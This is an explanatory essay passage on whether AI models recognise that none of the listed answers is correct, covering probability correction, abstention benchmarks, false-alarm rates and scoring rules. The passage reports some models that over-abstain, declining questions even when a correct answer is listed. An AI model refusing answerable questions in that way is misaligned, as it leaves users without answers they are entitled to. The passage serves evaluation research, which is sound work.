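(2/98) × (70/30) = 1/21

This is a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%. More generally,

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a missing answer in use)/(odds in training)

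Here the correction always divides the stated odds by 21:

| Stated probability that the answer is missing | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 99% | 82% |

The listed answers then share the remaining probability in their original proportions. If the model gave 50% to a missing answer, 40% to A and 10% to B, the corrected figures are 4.5%, 76.4% and 19.1%. With a confidence target of 75%, the uncorrected model would abstain, but it should answer A because A's corrected probability is above the target.

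The rate of questions with no correct option in actual use has to be estimated, for example through an audit. If reviewers check 1,000 real questions and find 20 with no correct option, the true rate is probably between about 1.1% and 2.9%. A stated 50% would then be corrected to between about 2.5% and 6.5%.

This correction also needs the model's probabilities to be accurate on questions like those in the training set, and it assumes that only the rate of missing answers has changed. If real questions with missing answers look different from the constructed ones, the factor of 70/30 is wrong. A model that returns only an answer or "I don't know" gives no probability to correct, which is a reason to train models to state probabilities even if the user will see only an answer or a refusal.

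The experiments above fit this account, though none isolates the effect. A similar problem appears in models that locate an object in an image from a description. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) reports that two standard training methods gradually made a model better at recognising that an object was absent than at finding one that was present. The paper's method, which rebalances the rewards, kept accuracy high on both tasks.

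### From constructed gaps to real ones

Training data can include only the kinds of missing answers that somebody knew how to construct. A model trained on these examples might learn to notice when no listed answer fits, which would help with new kinds, or it might instead learn what the constructed examples have in common.

Shi and colleagues have the most encouraging result. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B only on maths problems, the share of unanswerable factual questions it declined rose from 1% to 94%. However, a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on this measure, and they did not report how often Qwen2.5-7B declined factual questions that have answers.

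Tam and colleagues found that some of the ability to recognize missing answers carried over to difficult science questions that they had not used for training, but so did the loss of accuracy when a correct answer was listed. Preference training raised accuracy from 18.2% to 38.9% when "none of the above" was right, and lowered it from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was offered but wrong. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* also reports gains on two image benchmarks that its training did not cover.

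*ZeroPoint* (2026) provides more direct evidence against carry-over. It compares two ways of representing "none of these" in a small model that chooses among options or returns no answer. One treats it as an extra class that the model learns from examples, and the other gives it a fixed score of zero that every real option has to beat. The test used categories that had never been removed from the list of options during training. The learned class had an AUROC of 0.472 for recognising that the right option was missing, slightly worse than chance. The fixed zero reached 0.672, which is still weak.

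Fixing the score for "none of these" at zero probably helps because it preserves the overall level of the other scores, which softmax alone discards. "None of these" then gets 0.2% when the other scores are 6, 3 and 1, but 26% when they are 1, −2 and −4.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on examples of abstaining have trouble abstaining on other subjects, and that later training on other tasks can weaken the behaviour.

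A designer can check whether the training carries over to new kinds of missing answer by reserving some kinds for testing, as *ZeroPoint* did with categories. For a model that advises food inspectors, the training cases might omit kitchen-related explanations, while the test cases omit equipment faults. The test should also include cases with no missing answer, so that a model can't pass by always answering "none of these".

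## Testing whether a model allows for missing answers

A simple test shows whether a language model can reject an incomplete list. The tester takes multiple-choice questions that the model reliably answers correctly, deletes the right option from each, and lets the model either choose one of the remaining options or decline. Since the model can answer the original questions, it should decline, but models often choose a wrong option instead.

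### Deleting the right option

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, from October 2026, applied this test to maths questions with ten options. Deleting the labelled answer can still leave a right answer in the list. For example, one question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options included both 1:04, the labelled answer, and 15:60. The researchers dropped 72 of the 1,237 questions because another option could also be right, and 47 more because of errors in the labelled answer, which left 1,118.

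Each model first answered the original questions three times, then saw them again with only the nine remaining options. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "ABSTAIN", and instructed the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The main result covers only the questions that the model first got right all three times, so its failures are unlikely to come from not knowing the answer.

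| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Wrong choices on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

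GPT-5 chose a wrong option on about 110 of the 1,080 questions it had reliably solved. Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate, but almost a quarter of its responses were incomplete or unreadable and did not count. The GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models date from April and August 2025, and none of the nine models tested was among the strongest available by December 2026. GPT-5 also ran at a low reasoning setting, so these figures don't show the best it could do.

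The instructions mattered much more than the penalty. When the researchers varied the penalty between half a point and two points, GPT-5-mini's rate stayed at about 13%. Changing the wording had these effects:

| Wrong choices on reliably solved questions | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" | "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
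| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |

It makes sense that the penalty had little effect. A model that has worked out the right answer should give the other nine options almost no probability, so even the smallest penalty should make it abstain. Such a model also has no reason to be unsure, which may be why the second instruction helped so little.

Two of GPT-5-mini's responses show what can go wrong. In one, it calculated that a sum was about 1.58198 and chose 1.618 as the closest option. In the other, it correctly found that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was missing, but then decided that the question must have been intended as a related problem whose answer, 6, was on the list. Such a guess can be sensible in an exam, where misprints happen. Under this scoring rule, choosing 6 raises the expected score if there is more than a 20% chance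 that the answer key agrees. But to make that guess, the model had to assume that the list was complete, even though the prompt had warned that it might not be.

Other conditions produced higher rates. When the prompt asked for an answer without any reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option on 69.5% of the questions it had reliably solved in that format. GPT-5-mini's rate was 42.2% on 340 questions from many subjects, but these had only four options to begin with, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

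### Counting false alarms

This test offers "ABSTAIN" only when the right answer is missing, so a model that always abstains would get a perfect score. One of the preference-trained models in the previous section would score very well, although it usually declined to answer even when the right answer was listed.

In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They showed eight models photos of crops, weeds and pests. Each photo came with a list of up to four named classes, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know". The right class was missing from 30% of the lists. The wrong classes were either similar to the right one, such as other diseases of the same crop, or taken from other datasets, such as a disease of a different crop.

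| Share of lists rejected | Similar options, right class missing | Similar options, right class listed | Options from other datasets, right class missing | Options from other datasets, right class listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.5% | 15.4% | 62.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42.1% | 16.2% | 57.2% | 25.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 62.4% | 29.5% | 76.0% | 42.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.2% | 32.5% | 66.5% | 49.4% |

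Muse Glimmer rejects the most lists with a missing answer, but it also wrongly rejects many complete lists. With similar options, Gemma is about three times as likely to reject a list when the right class is missing as when it is there (45.5% divided by 15.4%). Suppose the right class is missing from 2% of the questions that users ask. After Gemma rejects a list, the odds that the class really is missing are about

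(2/98) × 3 ≈ 0.06

so only about 6% of its rejections would be right. In the benchmark, where 30% of lists lack the right class, the figure is about 56%. Less similar options make Gemma reject more lists of both kinds, and its ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.2.

A single accuracy score hides this trade-off. If *r* is the share of questions with a missing answer, then

accuracy = *r* × (accuracy when it is missing) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when it is listed)

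When the options come from other datasets, Muse Glimmer would rank first of seven models if half of the questions lacked a correct option, but fourth if 10% did, even though its answers would be the same. Ranario and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for questions with and without a correct option.

Their study doesn't separate questions a model can answer from those it can't, which was the main strength of the maths study. Even when the right class was listed, no model chose it more than 54% of the time. Many of the failures may therefore come from not recognising the plant or disease. The "I don't know" option didn't help to separate these two kinds of question either, because models rarely chose it, and did so about as often when the right class was listed as when it was missing.

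### How plausible the wrong options are

Rejecting a list of options is easier when every option is obviously wrong. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, tested in October 2026. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above" when that was the only correct choice.

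| Wrong options | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random software tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Related passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of human rights law | 37% | 7% | 17% |

In the last row, the models read the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and had to choose which of ten articles had been violated. In all 153 cases, none of the ten had been violated, so nobody had to delete an answer. The low rates suggest that deleting answers may give too favourable a picture. But the models may instead have chosen an article because such cases usually end in a violation, as about 85% of those in the full test set do.

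Without a "none of the above" option, Jev and Liquid d1 still chose an answer from every list that had no correct choice. They gave their first choice an average probability of 49% to 87%, depending on the task. GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused to answer, but developers can't interpret a refusal as a probability.

Munot also gives some indirect evidence about false alarms. When a list of ten tools included the right one and ended with "None", the models chose the right tool 67% to 80% of the time, so they wrongly chose "None" at most a third of the time.

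Plausible wrong options have the same effect when the questions are about videos. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer to such questions with "None of the above". The wrong options were closer in meaning to the deleted answer in questions about the order and timing of events. Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" for 17.4% of all questions, but for only 2.3% of those that required reasoning about time.

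### Confidence and reasons

Wang and colleagues found that, in six models, the probability of the chosen option had nearly the same distribution before and after they deleted the right answer from the list. For two versions of Gemma 3, that probability was usually close to 100% in both cases. A developer therefore can't rely on a drop in confidence to identify lists that lack the right answer.

Being able to answer the original question helps a model a little in detecting that the correct answer is missing. The published figures imply that Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" for about 23% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and about 5% of the others. With more frames of each video, models answered more of the original questions correctly but detected fewer missing answers.

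Asking Qwen3-VL to check each option step by step raised its detection rate from 17.4% to 48.2%. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, and its average response grew from 8 tokens to more than 1,000. The study doesn't measure false alarms, so part of the improvement may come from rejecting more lists whether or not they contain the correct answer. Nearly all the models rejected fewer than 3% of lists when the prompt didn't mention that the correct answer might be missing. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are no longer current.

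A model can reject all the listed answers for the wrong reason. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) deleted a necessary premise from finance exam questions, replaced the reference answer with "none of the above", and checked both the model's choice and its explanation. On the English questions, a finance model called Fin-R1-7B chose "none of the above" 84.5% of the time but correctly identified the missing premise only 42.5% of the time. For another finance model, XuanYuan3-70B, the figures were 84.7% and 8.4%. The paper lists the same scores to two decimal places with and without the reference answer for three other models, so it would be unwise to rely on those scores.

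Explanations matter because a model that rejects a list of answers for no good reason may not reject one in other settings. Language also made a difference, as GPT-5.1-mini chose "none of the above" for 68% of the English questions but only 31% of the Chinese ones.

### Questions that the evidence cannot settle

Other benchmarks test whether a model declines questions that have no definite answer. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), for example, contains 20 datasets covering unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information. Dai and colleagues cite it as evidence that even models trained to reason struggle with questions that leave out necessary details. Most of the cases in AbstentionBench involve a problem with the question rather than a hypothesis missing from the list of answers.

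*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) tests whether a model answers when the evidence settles a question and abstains when it doesn't. The prompt describes 128 possible versions of an invented language, and three clues narrow them to 16. In one example, all 16 translate "helu" as "fox", but half put the subject first in a sentence and half put the verb first. The model should therefore answer a question about the meaning of "helu" and abstain on one about word order. Every set of clues comes with one question of each kind, so a model that always answers or always abstains gets only half of the decisions right.

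Four older Qwen models, which had to respond without writing out their reasoning, answered almost equally often whether or not the clues settled the question. A much larger model that wrote out its reasoning scored about 67%. The questions come in groups of eight, and the larger model got all eight right in only 11 of 192 groups.

The true language is always among the 128, so the test measures ignorance about which listed language is correct and doesn't involve reserving probability for an unlisted one. But its paired design would work equally well for cases where the true answer is missing from the list.

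### Checking whether probabilities are coherent

A reserve must also be consistent with a model's other probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, those probabilities imply a price of $1.10 for a pair of bets that will return exactly $1.

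Three models answered questions about related future events in 30 scenarios. When the questions came in separate chats, the answers usually allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The same method could test a reserve. The Stanford doctors described earlier gave "none of the above" 50%, but 69% in total when three of the diagnoses it covered were listed separately. Suppose a model gave these answers in two separate chats. A tester could pay the model 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if none of the diagnoses on the shorter list is correct. The tester could then sell the model separate $1 bets on the three added diagnoses and on "none of the above" from the longer list, for 69 cents in total. The four bets together pay $1 in exactly the same cases as the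 first bet, so the model loses 19 cents whatever the diagnosis. A defender could reply that the longer list is itself evidence, since somebody thought those diagnoses worth naming. The tester can weaken this objection by telling the model that a computer chose at random which diagnoses to name.

Coherence isn't enough, though. A model that always gives "none of the above" a probability of zero can be perfectly coherent.

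Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update their probabilities, using a game where a model identifies an invented protein from the results of experiments. The model receives a prior over eight types of protein and all the information needed to calculate the exact posterior. Without reasoning, models ended up giving the true type at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian did. Newer models came close to the exact posterior when they used reasoning, and one that could also run code did so even when the posterior had no simple formula.

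The true protein is always one of the eight, so the game doesn't test whether a model reserves probability for other answers. In a second game, where models guess an animal from yes-or-no questions, the program divides all the probability among the animals the model has proposed so far. Any animal the model hasn't proposed gets zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule.

### Designing a fuller test

A better version of the basic test combines the controls from these studies:

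1. Ask the original questions several times and keep those that the model always answers correctly.
2. Make two versions of each question, one without the right option and one without a wrong option. Offer "none of the above" in both.
3. Include some questions with obviously wrong options and some with similar ones, and vary the order.
4. Report how often the model rejects each kind of list, and how often it handles both versions of a question correctly.

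The second step gives both versions the same number of options. Otherwise, a model might learn that nine options mean one is missing. Such shortcuts are easy to overlook. In an early version of Xu and Guan's benchmark, a rule that ignored the clues' content could get 93% of the decisions right.

The order of the options can change a model's answers. When Wang and colleagues moved "None of the above" to different positions, Qwen3-VL's detection rate ranged from 18% to 30%. Munot gave decision models five identical copies of a correct option and found an average gap of 17 to 79 percentage points between the highest and lowest probabilities for the copies. If a test uses only one order, the probability a model reserves for "none of the above" may partly reflect that option's position.

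The test should also include problems where the model has to infer from the data that its list is incomplete, as with the invented words in an earlier section whose meanings weren't on the program's list. Suppose a tester generates sequences of 20 coin tosses. In 90% of the sequences, the coin has either a 30% or a 70% chance of landing heads, and in the other 10% it follows another rule. The tester tells the model these percentages and asks for the probability of "some other rule" for each sequence.

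If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, each listed hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 0.3¹⁰ × 0.7¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. A crude catch-all that treats all sequences as equally likely gives it 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The posterior for "some other rule" should therefore rise from 10% to about 39% even if the model hasn't detected the pattern, and much higher if it has. A well-calibrated model's posterior for "some other rule" should average about 10% over all the sequences.

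Forecasts with a "something else" option are closer to real use. Filbry and colleagues illustrate their method by asking whether Brazil, France, Germany or Italy will win the football World Cup, a list that leaves out Argentina, the 2022 winner. Most models could easily name the missing teams, so questions with less obvious alternatives are a better test. For example, a tester could ask whether the next major failure at a data centre will come from a power cut, a software error, a cyberattack or something else. The tester has to decide beforehand who will judge the cause, because people may be tempted afterwards to stretch one of the listed options to fit what happened.

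### Scoring a stated reserve

Let τ be the probability that the model gives to "something else", and let *y* be 1 if the outcome was unlisted and 0 if it was listed. Two common scores are the squared penalty, (τ − *y*)², and the log loss, which is −ln τ if the outcome was unlisted and −ln(1 − τ) if it was listed. Lower is better for both, and both reward a model for stating its true probability. If 5% of outcomes are unlisted, the averages are:

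| Stated reserve | Average squared penalty | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.292 |

Log loss is better than the squared penalty for testing small reserves, because the squared penalty is nearly the same for a reserve of zero as for the correct one. Log loss also enforces Cromwell's rule, since a model that assigned zero probability to unlisted outcomes receives an infinite loss if even one occurs.

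That can be too harsh when the zero comes from rounding. Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions report probabilities to two decimal places, so 0.00 could mean anything below 0.5%. A tester can replace zeros with a small number, but the penalty then depends on the number chosen. The penalty for each unlisted outcome is 13.8 if zero is replaced with one in a million, as in Filbry and colleagues' protein game, but only 5.3 if it is replaced with 0.5%.

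A model can reserve the right probability for unlisted outcomes on average but the wrong amount on individual questions. Suppose a tenth of the questions have a 41% chance of an unlisted outcome and the rest have a 1% chance, for an average of 5%. A model that always states 5% has an average log loss of 0.199, while one that states 41% and 1% on the right questions has a lower loss of 0.118. The tester should also score the reserve separately from the listed options, because accurate forecasts among the listed options could offset a poor reserve in a combined score.

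### How little 500 forecasts can settle

Suppose a model reserves 1% for unlisted outcomes on each of 500 independent forecasts. If 1% is correct, we expect five unlisted outcomes, but any number from 1 to 10 is consistent with it at the 95% level. If five occur, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If none occurs, the tester can only rule out rates above about 0.6%.

Suppose a model reserves 1% for unlisted outcomes, and a tester wants to know whether the true rate is 2% instead. The tester is willing to reject a correct reserve about 5% of the time. With 500 forecasts, the tester should reject the 1% figure if at least 10 outcomes are unlisted. This test would detect a true rate of 2% only about 54% of the time. With 1,000 forecasts and a threshold of 16, it would detect that rate about 85% of the time. Smaller reserves need far more data. Even if no unlisted outcome occurs,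 showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 forecasts.

These numbers hold only if the outcomes are independent. If the forecasts come in groups of ten that depend on the same event, and each group is right or wrong together, 500 forecasts give only as much information as 50 independent ones. If the true rate of unlisted outcomes is 1%, the chance of seeing none is then 61%.

Deleting answers avoids this problem, because a tester can create as many incomplete lists as needed. With 1,080 questions, the margin of error on GPT-5's 10.2% is about 2 percentage points. But the 10.2% measures how often GPT-5 overlooks a missing answer, not how often answers are missing in practice. A developer needs both rates to judge how far to trust the model when it accepts or rejects a list.

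### Answers that nobody knows

Testers can delete only answers that they already know, and the control for ignorance keeps only questions that the model can answer too. A model can therefore pass by working out the answer and checking whether it is on the list. The food inspector couldn't do this, because she hadn't thought of contaminated strips. She had to recognise that both of her hypotheses fitted the data badly, and a high score on deleted answers is weak evidence that a model would do the same.

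Testers could come closer to her situation with a model whose training data ends before some discovery. They would give it the evidence available at the time and the explanations scientists were then considering, and ask how likely it is that none of them is right. They would have to make sure the training data contained no later text. They would also need to include cases in which one of the explanations turned out to be correct, because otherwise a model could do well by always answering that none of them is likely to be right.

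Forecasts avoid part of the problem, because neither the model nor the tester knows the answer when the model states its reserve. But somebody still has to identify the outcome later. If the strips were contaminated and nobody at the inspector's office thinks of that, the office will record the kitchen as the cause, and a model that correctly put a high probability on "something else" will get a bad score.
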